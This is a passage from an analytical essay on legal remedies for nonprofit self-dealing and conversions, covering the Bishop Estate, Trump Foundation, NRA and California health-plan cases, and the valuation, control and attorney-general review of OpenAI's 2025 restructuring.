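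The governor asked the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin published her preliminary findings within five weeks of the essay, in *Bronster releases preliminary report* (1997). The findings drew on talks with the essay's authors and with the court-appointed masters who had reviewed the estate's accounts in earlier years. The supreme court justices refused to cooperate with her. In December a court-appointed fact-finder submitted what ICNL's *Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy* calls a "scathing report" on how the trustees ran the schools, and most of the justices announced they would stop choosing trustees.

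On 10 September 1998 Bronster asked the probate court to remove the trustees and put a receiver in charge until it could find replacements. The state argued that the trustees had paid themselves too much, enriched themselves in other ways at the trust's expense, mismanaged its investments and neglected the schools. The trustees fought the removal and were still in office eight months later.

The Internal Revenue Service ended the stalemate. After examining the estate for years, it concluded that the trustees had treated it like a "personal investment club". In spring 1999 it threatened to revoke the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. Revocation would have cost the schools tens of millions of dollars a year in federal tax alone. Congress had created a narrower penalty in 1996, a tax on insiders who take excessive benefits from a charity, but the IRS could not use it to remove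 anyone from a board.

The trustees had a conflict of interest in negotiating with the IRS over their own removal, so the probate court had already appointed five special trustees to do it. In May 1999 Judge Kevin Chang temporarily removed four of the regular trustees, citing their "inaction and indifference". The fifth, Oswald Stender, stepped aside, and the special trustees took over the estate. Many people in Hawaii were delighted, but *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, also quotes critics who saw the ruling as a blow to native Hawaiians or an alarming example of what the IRS could force a charity to do.

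The critics had a point, because Chang acted to save the exemption, and a federal agency thereby obtained a change of leadership before any judge had ruled on most of the state's accusations. But the trustees had left him little choice. If he had waited for a full trial, the children might have suffered for what the trustees had done. He had reason to accept a weaker standard of proof for a temporary removal than for a permanent one.

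Bronster was no longer attorney general by then. Hawaii's governor appoints the attorney general with the state senate's consent, and in late April, about a week before Chang's order, the senate voted 14 to 11 against giving her another term. Many people saw the vote as punishment for the investigation. Because the post was appointed, she did not have to campaign for it, but legislators, some of whom had long-standing ties to the trustees, could deny her another term.

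In December 1999 the interim trustees asked the court to remove their predecessors permanently, according to Broken Trust's *Selected Sources and Background Documents*. By the end of that month, about 28 months after the essay appeared, all five had given up their seats for good. The dispute over money ended in 2000 with a settlement negotiated under Bronster's successor. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Insurer to Pay $25 Million to Settle Dispute in Hawaii* reported that critics thought the settlement was too lenient on the former trustees. They personally paid the trust nothing for the misuse of its assets, and the settlement sealed files that might have shown the public what had happened. Stender thought the state had achieved its aim, which was to remove the trustees and start again.

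The new rules dealt with the causes of the scandal more thoroughly than the settlement dealt with its costs. The probate court now chooses trustees from candidates proposed by a screening committee. Trustees serve limited terms for a small fraction of the old pay, and a chief executive runs the schools and the estate. In *Renewed Trust*, an essay by four of the original five authors, Brandt, King and colleagues (1999) credited the investigations with "major changes" in how the trustees governed. The scandal also led Hawaii's attorney general to set up a permanent unit to supervise charities, which was still operating two decades later (Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, *20 Years Ago, Bishop Estate Scandal Led to Strict Charities Oversight*, 2017).

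### The Trump Foundation

Nobody wanted to close the Bishop Estate, because it had a school to protect, but the Donald J. Trump Foundation had no staff or programmes of its own and mostly passed on donations. On 14 June 2018 New York's attorney general, Barbara Underwood, sued the foundation and its directors, then-President Trump and three of his children. She asked the court to dissolve the foundation. The same day, Trump wrote "I won't settle this case!" in a post quoted by The NonProfit Times.

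The main accusation concerned a fundraiser for veterans that Trump held in Iowa in January 2016, just before the state's presidential caucuses. It brought the foundation $2.8 million, but his campaign staff organised the event and decided which charities would get the money and when. Trump's benefit was political, and self-dealing need not involve financial gain. The foundation had also given $25,000 in 2013 to a political group supporting Florida's attorney general, a gift that the Federal Election Commission examined in *PMUR 611 / MUR 7425 (Donald J. Trump Foundation, et al.)*.

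The Trump Foundation's directors admitted that the board did not meet between 1999 and November 2018. Their admission was part of a list of agreed facts, which Montgomery McCracken's *Trump must pay 2million* (2019) describes. Because the board did not meet, nobody on it could have stopped the self-dealing.

After Judge Saliann Scarpulla refused to dismiss the case in November 2018, the foundation agreed to dissolve under her supervision. The parties settled most of the remaining issues in October 2019 and left her to decide how much Trump should pay. The attorney general wanted the full $2.8 million. In the New York Supreme Court's *People of the State of New York v. Trump*, issued on 7 November 2019, Scarpulla found that Trump had breached his duty to the foundation by letting his campaign run the fundraiser and use it for political ends. She ordered him to pay $2 million rather than the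 full amount because the money raised had eventually reached veterans' charities.

That reason does not easily explain the figure of $2 million. If the veterans' charities received all the money, the delay was the main harm to the foundation's intended beneficiaries. The payment makes more sense as a penalty for using a charity's money to win votes.

Trump had paid the $2 million in damages by 10 December, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump pays $2 million in damages ordered by judge* (2019). His payment and the foundation's remaining $1.78 million went to eight charities with no connection to his family, which received about $470,000 each. Courthouse News Service lists Army Emergency Relief, City Meals-on-Wheels and the United Negro College Fund among them. Trump accepted restrictions on future charity work and had to report to the attorney general if he founded another charity.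 The three children had to take training. The judge ordered the payment just under 17 months after the lawsuit was filed.

### The National Rifle Association

New York's next attempt to dissolve a nonprofit for self-dealing failed. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, has been a New York nonprofit corporation since 1871 and began with a $25,000 grant from the state legislature, according to New York Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022). It says it has about five million members. In August 2020 Attorney General Letitia James sued the NRA and four of its current or former executives, including its long-serving chief, Wayne LaPierre. She accused them of diverting tens of millions of dollars to personal trips, no-show contracts and other improper spending. She asked the court to dissolve the NRA, remove the executives and order repayment.

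The NRA first tried to escape its state regulator by filing for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021 and saying it would reincorporate there. A federal judge dismissed the case that May, ruling that the NRA had not filed in good faith and was trying to gain an advantage over the regulator.

On 2 March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen of New York's trial court dismissed the claim to dissolve the NRA but let most of the rest of the case proceed. He wrote that the allegations told "a grim story of greed, self-dealing, and lax financial oversight", as quoted in the Brooklyn Eagle's *Judge blocks NY’s bid to shutter NRA, but lawsuit continues* (2022). But they described harm to the NRA and its members, and New York law required a kind of harm to the public before the state could dissolve the organization. Crowell & Moring's *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General’s Bid* (2022) points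 out that Cohen reached this conclusion while assuming that James could prove the corruption she alleged.

Cohen had two further reasons for rejecting dissolution. Fines, repayment and removal could deal with the misspending without closing the NRA, and dissolution might burden the free speech and assembly of its millions of members. That burden would not always prevent dissolution, but was a reason to treat it as "the last option, not the first", Courthouse News Service reported. The NRA's lawyer, William Brewer, welcomed the decision in American Rifleman's *NRA Prevails Over NYAG* (2022) and promised to fight the remaining claims.

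LaPierre announced his resignation days before the trial opened in January 2024. On 23 February the jury found that he had breached his duties and cost the NRA $5.4 million. He had already repaid about $1 million, so he still owed roughly $4.4 million. The jury ordered the former treasurer, Wilson Phillips, to repay $2 million. It found that the general counsel, John Frazer, had also breached his duties, but it did not order him to pay anything. It held the NRA itself responsible for mismanaging its assets and failing to protect whistleblowers.

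The jury decided who had done wrong and how much it had cost the NRA, and Cohen decided on other remedies. In July 2024 he barred LaPierre from any paid position at the NRA for ten years. He refused James's request for an independent monitor, which he thought would be slow, expensive and disruptive. He was also uneasy about putting a government-backed overseer inside a political organisation. By then LaPierre had left and the board had chosen a new chief executive. Unlike Cooper Union's trustees, the NRA had not agreed to a monitor.

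A final judgment followed in December 2024, four years and four months after James sued. It required changes to the NRA's governance and compliance procedures but left the NRA to run itself.

James's critics could say that she had asked for far too much, and that trying to destroy a political opponent made a sound case look partisan. She had called the NRA a "terrorist organization" while running for office in 2018. But the weaker remedies that Cohen preferred depended on a long trial, and LaPierre remained in charge of the organisation he was accused of plundering until the jury was about to hear the evidence. Hawaii avoided this problem by removing trustees temporarily, but it did so before a full hearing.

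### Fitting the remedy to the wrong

Removal suits a charity that still has work to do, because it removes the people responsible and lets the school or university keep running. But someone has to choose their replacements. The Regents chose Adelphi's new trustees, and a court chose the Bishop Estate's. The NRA's members elect its board, so a judge who replaced it would have overridden their votes as well as removing the wrongdoers. If a court removed the OpenAI Foundation's directors for self-dealing, whoever chose their replacements would gain substantial influence over an AI company.

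Whether a charity is dissolved depends less on how badly its directors behaved than on what would be lost. The accusations against the NRA's executives involved far more money than the Trump Foundation case, but only the Trump Foundation closed. It also closed by agreement, so its dissolution is weak evidence of what a judge would order against a charity that resisted. Its assets were easy to divide among eight charities because they were cash. The OpenAI Foundation's most important asset is control of a company, which could not sensibly be split that way. Another charity would have to take over that control, and a court would need to consider whether that charity was fit to oversee the development of powerful AI.

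Repayment often falls short, although it should be the simplest remedy to set because the records show what the insiders took. In Hawaii an insurer paid, and LaPierre owed a small part of what James said the NRA had lost. A wealthy executive could treat such sums as a business expense, so the bar on holding office may deter more.

These remedies give a regulator a fairly clear course if it can prove that a lab's leaders have profited improperly. If anyone proved the conflicts of interest that critics have alleged at OpenAI, the natural response would be to remove the people involved and recover the money, and the company could continue under other leaders. This would not establish whether OpenAI was developing AI safely. Similarly, Adelphi's new trustees still had to decide what the university should teach after they dismissed a president who had cost it too much.

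## Turning a nonprofit into a business and pricing the public's share

A charity's leaders have the most to gain from self-dealing when the charity becomes a business. In a conversion, a nonprofit's operations become for-profit, and people who ran them for a salary may end up owning part of them. If they also influence the price the charity receives, they can become rich without any improper billing.

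Under the basic legal rule, a nonprofit may sell its business, but the proceeds must keep serving its charitable purpose or one close to it. States apply this rule through a fairly standard procedure. The charity first notifies the state. California, for instance, requires 20 days' notice to the attorney general before a charity disposes of substantially all its assets. An independent appraiser then estimates what a willing buyer would pay for the whole business, including its reputation and expected earnings. The buyer pays that amount, in cash or shares, to a charity, often a new foundation with its own board. Regulators also check what the executives and directors will receive, and may forbid bonuses or cheap shares.

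The valuation is the weak point in a conversion. Suppose a health plan is worth $100 million and its managers persuade a regulator that it is worth $20 million. If they then buy it by paying a foundation $20 million, the public loses $80 million, although the paperwork records a sale at the full appraised price.

### The health plans

California learned this in the 1980s, when nonprofit health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed fee, began to convert. PacifiCare's conversion in 1984 produced about $360,000 for charity, according to figures that consumer advocates later publicised, and within about a year the company's market value was roughly $45 million. New capital and investors' enthusiasm for such companies may explain some of this more than hundredfold difference, but hardly all of it.

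Later conversions produced more for the public. When Health Net converted in 1992, the new California Wellness Foundation received about $300 million and most of the company's shares. In San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, Richard Tate, the California Wellness Foundation's chief executive, credits "forward-thinking Attorneys General". The state's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, also played a large part in these deals.

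In 1993 Blue Cross of California tried to avoid a conversion by moving most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and selling about a fifth of the shares to the public. Blue Cross itself remained a nonprofit and argued that, because it had not converted, it did not owe the public a foundation. Consumer groups and state regulators disagreed. In 1996 Blue Cross gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment. OpenAI's critics cite this as a precedent in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

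Blue Cross's failed argument is relevant to OpenAI, which also built its business in a subsidiary under a nonprofit parent. A charity can keep its name, its board and its tax exemption while the value of its work passes to a subsidiary's investors. Regulators who wait for the parent to change its legal form may therefore act too late.

WellPoint went on to buy other converted plans, and in 2001 it agreed to pay about $1.3 billion for CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal in March 2003, after more than a year of review. He concluded that CareFirst's board had run a flawed sale, had not shown that the price was fair and had neglected the insurer's nonprofit mission. He also objected to the bonuses, worth tens of millions of dollars, that the executives negotiating the sale would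 receive if it went through, because Maryland's conversion law did not allow charitable assets to enrich insiders. The state legislature then had most of the board replaced, and CareFirst remained a nonprofit.

Larsen had a statutory advantage that OpenAI's regulators lacked. Maryland's statute on health conversions required CareFirst to get his approval and to satisfy him that the deal served the public interest. No such statute covers AI labs. An attorney general who objected to OpenAI's plans would have had to rely on general charity law and, if OpenAI resisted, persuade a judge.

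The foundations created by California's conversions have lasted. The California Endowment spent about $1 billion over the ten years from 2010 on a campaign to improve health in 14 poor communities. It is hard to tell whether the campaign made people healthier, because a programme that covers whole neighbourhoods has no obvious comparison group. The foundations have at least kept their independence. The California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation both signed the petition on OpenAI that the San Francisco Foundation announced.

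When Empire Blue Cross converted in 2002, New York's legislature instead took 95% of the proceeds for the state, largely to raise health workers' pay, and left 5% for a foundation. Consumer groups sued, and the state's highest court ruled against them in 2005. Setting a fair price therefore does not protect the public's share if the legislature can spend it.

### What the OpenAI Foundation received

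The restructuring of October 2025 removed the caps on investors' profits. In exchange for its claim on everything above them, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts its holding at 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. The implied value of the whole company is

$130 billion ÷ 0.26 = $500 billion.

Microsoft's stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, implies the same total value. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, or about $235 billion. The announcement of Microsoft's stake, quoted by Sherwood News, gives the percentage on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts convertible securities as if they had already become shares.

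In September 2025, less than seven weeks before the deal closed, OpenAI outlined a stake of at least $100 billion for its nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025). A $100 billion stake would have been 20% of the company at a value of $500 billion. The final stake was $30 billion larger, but the attorneys general may not have caused the increase, because OpenAI had named only a minimum and may have planned the final figure all along.

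The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a price fixed now. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. If the fixed price is K, the share price at the end is S and the warrant covers N shares, then

value of the warrant = N × (S − K) if S is above K, and zero otherwise.

If the October 2025 share price is set to 1, K is 10. The payment for each share covered would be zero at a final price of 9, 2 at a price of 12, and 10 at a price of 20. OpenAI's description does not give N, so outsiders cannot calculate how large the total payment might be. The test depends on the share price, not the company's value, which rises whenever OpenAI sells new shares.

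The latest official figures are in the Foundation's tax return for 2025, which The New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. The nonprofit started the year with about $14 million on hand. At the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. An option that may never pay out can still be worth a lot today if there is some chance of an enormous gain.

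New investors have since reduced the Foundation's percentage. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a "pre-money" valuation of $730 billion, meaning the value before the new cash arrived. The round eventually raised $122 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. If everyone paid the same price and the Foundation bought no shares, its percentage fell to

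26% × 730 ÷ (730 + 122) = 22.3%.

Dilution of this kind does not make a shareholder poorer if the new investors pay a fair price, because the company also gains their cash. The Foundation would have held 26% of $730 billion before the round and 22.3% of $852 billion after it, or about $190 billion either way. Converge Digest reported at the time that the stake was worth more than $180 billion.

In November 2026 OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and could raise up to $9 billion more. That round is too small to change the percentage much.

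| Date | Value of OpenAI Group | Foundation's share | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | about 22% | about $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about 22% | about $275 billion |

*The 2026 rows are estimates from the funding rounds and leave out the warrant.*

The estimate for November 2026 could easily be off by $15 billion or more, since OpenAI may have issued other shares to employees or in acquisitions. If the Foundation's stake was worth only $180 billion in February, the same method gives about $260 billion now. Investors who paid $11 billion bought less than 1% of the company, and the Foundation could not expect to sell its stake of more than a fifth at the same price. A fall in AI shares before the stock market listing planned for 2027 would also reduce the value of all its holdings.

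### Whether the nonprofit was underpaid

Critics of OpenAI's conversion base their case on the fact that the nonprofit once owned everything. More than fifty organisations signed the San Francisco Foundation's petition, which put OpenAI's charitable assets at up to $300 billion. They asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the conversion until he had calculated the assets' full market value and directed OpenAI to transfer that amount to independent nonprofits.

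The $300 billion figure was about what investors then thought the whole company was worth. But part of that value belonged to the investors, who had put in billions of dollars in return for a contractual claim on the profits. The nonprofit was owed the value of its own rights, which were control of the company and any profits left after investors reached their caps.

Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which the consumer group sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in September 2025, focuses on the caps. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in less than two years, and Public Citizen thought much of the rise came from investors expecting the caps to be removed. It proposed estimating what OpenAI would be worth with the caps in place and subtracting that from $500 billion. It argued that the nonprofit should receive at least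 the difference, and that this might well exceed $100 billion.

A charity that demanded the whole gain from removing the caps would leave new investors no reason to agree. Part of that gain came from those investors, who were willing to supply money on the new terms and might have refused on the old ones. But Public Citizen was right that even a large payment to the charity can be too small.

A simplified calculation shows what the nonprofit was betting on. Let P be all the profit that OpenAI ever distributes and C the total that investors could take under the caps. Under the old terms the nonprofit would get P − C once investors had taken their share, and under the new terms it gets 0.26P, ignoring the warrant and later dilution. The two are equal when

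P − C = 0.26P, or P = C ÷ 0.74.

According to evidence in Musk's lawsuit, C, the amount that others would receive before the nonprofit under the old terms, was more than $250 billion. If C were exactly $250 billion, the old and new terms would give the nonprofit the same amount at about $338 billion in total distributions. If OpenAI distributed $300 billion, the nonprofit would get $78 billion under the new terms and $50 billion under the old. If it distributed $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $260 billion under the new terms and $750 billion under the old.

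OpenAI responds that it could not have earned $1 trillion under the old terms, because it needed to raise hundreds of billions of dollars and investors disliked the caps. If the new structure lets it earn $1 trillion, the nonprofit comes out ahead as long as OpenAI would have earned less than $510 billion under the old one, but nobody can check what it would have earned. Press reports in 2023 said that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have delayed the nonprofit's share and made it worth less. The warrant gives back some of what the nonprofit lost in the most profitable futures, but the amount depends on N, which is undisclosed.

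The one actual bid came in February 2025, when a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets that the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI's board rejected it. As a competitor, Musk had reasons to raise the price of the restructuring, so his offer is poor evidence of what OpenAI was worth. But it made it harder for the board to defend accepting much less.

Both attorneys general let the deal proceed, relying on a finding that it was financially fair to the nonprofit. OpenAI reports that the nonprofit's directors had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. In *Oberly*, by contrast, the attorney general complained that the Kirby Foundation's directors had never consulted an investment bank. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was also hiring her own bank to examine the OpenAI plan.

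A finding of financial fairness usually means that the terms fall within a range a reasonable adviser could defend, not that the charity got the best terms available. That range is wide for a company whose valuation rose by 150% in the following year. Most of the directors who approved the exchange also sit on the board of the company on the other side of it. In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition was still asking for an independent valuation, to be completed before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The coalition told Bonta that evidence from the Musk trial suggested the nonprofit's assets "may not have been fully accounted for" (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

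The dispute is about what percentage of OpenAI the Foundation should have received, so the rise in the company's valuation does not itself show that the Foundation was cheated. PacifiCare's charitable beneficiaries got a fixed sum and missed the later gains, but the Foundation got shares, which rose in value along with everyone else's. It would have owned 26% whether appraisers had valued the company at $300 billion or $800 billion, so another estimate of OpenAI's worth would not settle the dispute. An appraiser would have to compare the October 2025 value of the nonprofit's old rights with that of the rights held by Microsoft, the other investors and the employees.

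### Keeping control instead of selling it

A controlling stake usually sells for more per share than a small one because its owner can replace the managers, change the strategy and decide whether to sell the company. A small shareholder can't do any of these alone. The OpenAI Foundation has far more control than its share of the profits would suggest, because special rights let it alone appoint and remove the company's directors. An OpenAI spokesman told Axios that the nonprofit would have a majority of the votes however many shares it owned (*OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure*, 2025). New investors have therefore reduced its share of the profits without reducing its formal control.

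Control may also be worth more to the Foundation than to an investor, because the Foundation can put safety ahead of profit. The health plans' foundations had no comparable reason to keep control, since they could improve health by making grants rather than running an insurance company. Because they gave up control, the price had to cover the entire business, whereas the OpenAI Foundation kept control and had to be paid only for the profit rights it surrendered. Its 26% is therefore less meagre, compared with what the health foundations received, than the percentage suggests.

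That defence works only if the control is real. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Altman's short-lived dismissal in 2023 supports both sides. Jill Horwitz, one of the three nonprofit specialists who wrote about the dismissal, asked Axios how the charitable purpose would govern the business if the nonprofit only appointed directors and decided whether to go public. If the Foundation never uses its power against the company's commercial interests, the control it received as part of its compensation has little practical value.

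By keeping control, the Foundation also gives up some of the independence that the health foundations gained. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the OpenAI Foundation and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She pointed out that the California conversions of the 1990s had deliberately avoided shared leadership and financial dependence. Her coalition wants the OpenAI Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Pennsylvania's officials once gave the Hershey trustees the same advice, and here too it conflicts with the case for keeping the shares. The OpenAI Foundation's special rights should make the choice easier, though, because it can sell some shares without necessarily losing the power to appoint the board.

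Public Citizen wanted to separate the two roles by giving the new shares to independent charities. The main benefit would have been grant-makers free to criticise OpenAI, like those created by the health conversions. But the charity responsible for safety would have had less money of its own, and the company might have found that charity easier to ignore.

The Foundation has so far given away little of its wealth. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, when its stake was worth $130 billion or more. Most large American foundations must spend about 5% of their assets each year, which on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity. That status also spares it the federal limits on private foundations' business holdings that forced the Kirby Foundation to sell its Alleghany shares. Judging the OpenAI Foundation's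 2025 grants against the 5% rule is a little unfair, since it had held its shares for only two months and could not readily sell them. It has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timetable.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, controls the drug company Novo Nordisk and uses the income to pay for research and health programmes. Critics of OpenAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants each year. They therefore object less to a charity controlling a company than to the same people running both.

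If the OpenAI Foundation agreed to give up its right to appoint the company's board, the states would have to price a second conversion. The October 2025 exchange did not include payment for that right, and if the company were listed, its shareholders might pay a great deal to end it. The Foundation's directors would then have to decide whether any sum could serve its purpose as well as keeping the right would.

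## How two attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI changed the plan while the attorneys general of Delaware and California were reviewing it, so the Foundation still appoints the company's board. The review took more than a year and never went before a judge. It ended in October 2025, when the officials agreed in two documents not to object to the restructuring, in return for about twenty promises from OpenAI.

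### The plan that changed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, after press reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. In a letter to OpenAI's lawyers, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), she asked to see the terms before any deal closed, so that charitable assets did not pass to private owners "without due consideration". OpenAI faced a deadline because it had promised investors that they could have their money back if it did not convert within two years.

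California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating too. On 6 December one of his deputies asked OpenAI what its assets were worth and how it planned to move them out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Six days later Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta to stop the conversion.

OpenAI (2024) published its plan on 27 December. A public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider" the interests of the people financing it. Charity law is meant to restrict boards in roughly this way, which made the argument an awkward one to put to two charity regulators.

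In April 2025 Bonta's office refused to let Elon Musk sue in its name as a relator. The same month, the coalition later known as EyesOnOpenAI petitioned Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets, and the Not for Private Gain group sent its open letter to both attorneys general. On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and credited talks with "civic leaders" and the attorneys general. Jennings's office also says she and Bonta prompted the change.

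How much OpenAI gave up in May is less clear. SoftBank, the Japanese investor, had agreed to invest $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. But SoftBank's finance chief told investors that "nothing has really changed" for the company, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry.

### The case against the first plan

Not for Private Gain (2025) made the fullest legal argument against the December plan. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. It argued first that OpenAI's purpose is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity, and that its business of building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. OpenAI's charter, a public statement of its principles, even commits it to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious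 rival gets close to AGI first.

The signatories then noted that the nonprofit's directors had to put the mission first even if the business never made a profit, and that the attorneys general could take them to court if they did not. By contrast, the directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its mission against shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders can sue over that balance. Moving control to such a company would therefore have removed decisions about AGI from the attorneys general's oversight. The letter cited *Oberly*, under which even independent directors cannot bind a charity to a deal that clearly threatens its purpose.

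The signatories believed that no price could make up for this. They imagined a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. Judge Kaus had reasoned similarly about the Queen of Angels hospital. The argument is stronger for OpenAI because the hospital's directors could have used the money to buy another hospital, but no comparable AI lab was for sale.

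OpenAI said it needed a conventional structure to compete for capital and staff. The signatories answered that making OpenAI more competitive would serve the mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI ahead than with one of its rivals ahead. They argued that the best reason to think so was the nonprofit's duty to the public, which the plan would remove. This is a good reply, but it assumes that OpenAI could have stayed at the frontier under its old structure. If it could not, the duty would have bound a lab with little influence over how anyone built AGI.

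The group asked the attorneys general to halt the plan, remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and give the board its own staff and budget. It also asked them to oversee these changes themselves or appoint an independent body to do so.

### OpenAI's defence of the second plan

OpenAI's lawyers set out its position in a letter to Bonta on 15 May 2025. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) replies to the coalition's petition rather than to *Not for Private Gain*. It also defends the revised plan, so it does not address the argument that no amount of money could replace control.

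The lawyers mainly argued that OpenAI was not selling or converting the nonprofit. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. They concluded that the health conversions of the 1990s were irrelevant, and added that the state had relied on a statute about health facilities in those cases. Queen of Angels weakens the second argument, because the court stopped the hospital's directors under general charity law.

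They also denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets. In 2019 the nonprofit had transferred assets to its capped-profit subsidiary and received a stake of equal value in return, according to an independent valuation. The nonprofit's charitable assets now consisted mainly of that stake and its right to profits above the caps. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, a charity that owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

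They argued that OpenAI needed to restructure because of the cost of computing. GPT-3, released in 2020, had required more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years before. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because its shares were unusual, and those who invested had made restructuring a condition. The finance professor Luigi Zingales, who signed the April letter, disagreed, arguing that capping investors' returns at 100 times the money invested hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds.

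The letter is weakest on directors' duties. The lawyers wrote that the existing structure always put the mission ahead of profit, but that the new company's directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. They did not explain why a charity should accept this change. Three days earlier, a follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain (2025) had raised the problem, arguing that if the nonprofit dismissed directors for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same legal duty to weigh profit and might have to make the same choice. The group asked for a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that put the mission first.

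The attorneys general also used the review to press OpenAI about its products. In September 2025, after reports linking ChatGPT to suicides, they met its lawyers and wrote to its board. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes them as saying that safe deployment is "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". *Too Much Chatter* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) notes that they also reminded the board that its restructuring was "subject to review". Bonta and Jennings had a stronger basis for intervening than Pennsylvania's attorney general had when he tried to protect chocolate workers' jobs. Those jobs were outside the Hershey school's purpose, while the safety of ChatGPT's users falls well within OpenAI's purpose of benefiting humanity.

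### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI formally notified California of the restructuring on 10 and 13 October 2025 and signed a memorandum with Bonta's office on 27 October. The text published by the California Attorney General (2025) has 28 numbered paragraphs, and the first 21 describe what OpenAI will do.

Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares. Only the power to appoint is exclusive. The company's certificate also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains. This would have been difficult at first. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would have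 needed

66.7% ÷ 74% = 90%

of the remaining votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. At the Foundation's present share of about 22%, they would need about 86%.

In the charity cases, outsiders usually had a say in who left the board. The Regents dismissed Adelphi's trustees, and Sweet Briar's critics drew up the list of new directors. The memorandum removed nobody from OpenAI's board and left the power to appoint directors with the board that had proposed giving up that power.

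Paragraph 8 partly grants the request in Not for Private Gain about directors' duties. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kaus likewise held Queen of Angels to its primary purpose, but in everything the hospital's directors did. OpenAI's directors may still balance the mission against profit on all other matters, so how they classify a decision can determine whether they may consider profit. A launch date, for example, can be both a commercial and a safety question. Not for Private Gain criticized the rule for not clearly extending to lobbying.

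Paragraphs 9 to 11 deal with the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. A contract with the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. The committee can order precautions, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives what its directors receive. A board resolution of September 2024 describes the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI had not published it when the deal closed.

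The power to halt a release resembles an injunction, except that the committee can use it without persuading a judge. Kolter's access to meetings resembles that of Kroll, the monitor at Cooper Union. Kroll could not block anything, so the committee has more formal power. But the attorney general chose Kroll, and the college had to publish its reports. OpenAI's committee consists of the Foundation's own directors, and the memorandum does not require it to publish its reasons or even record them.

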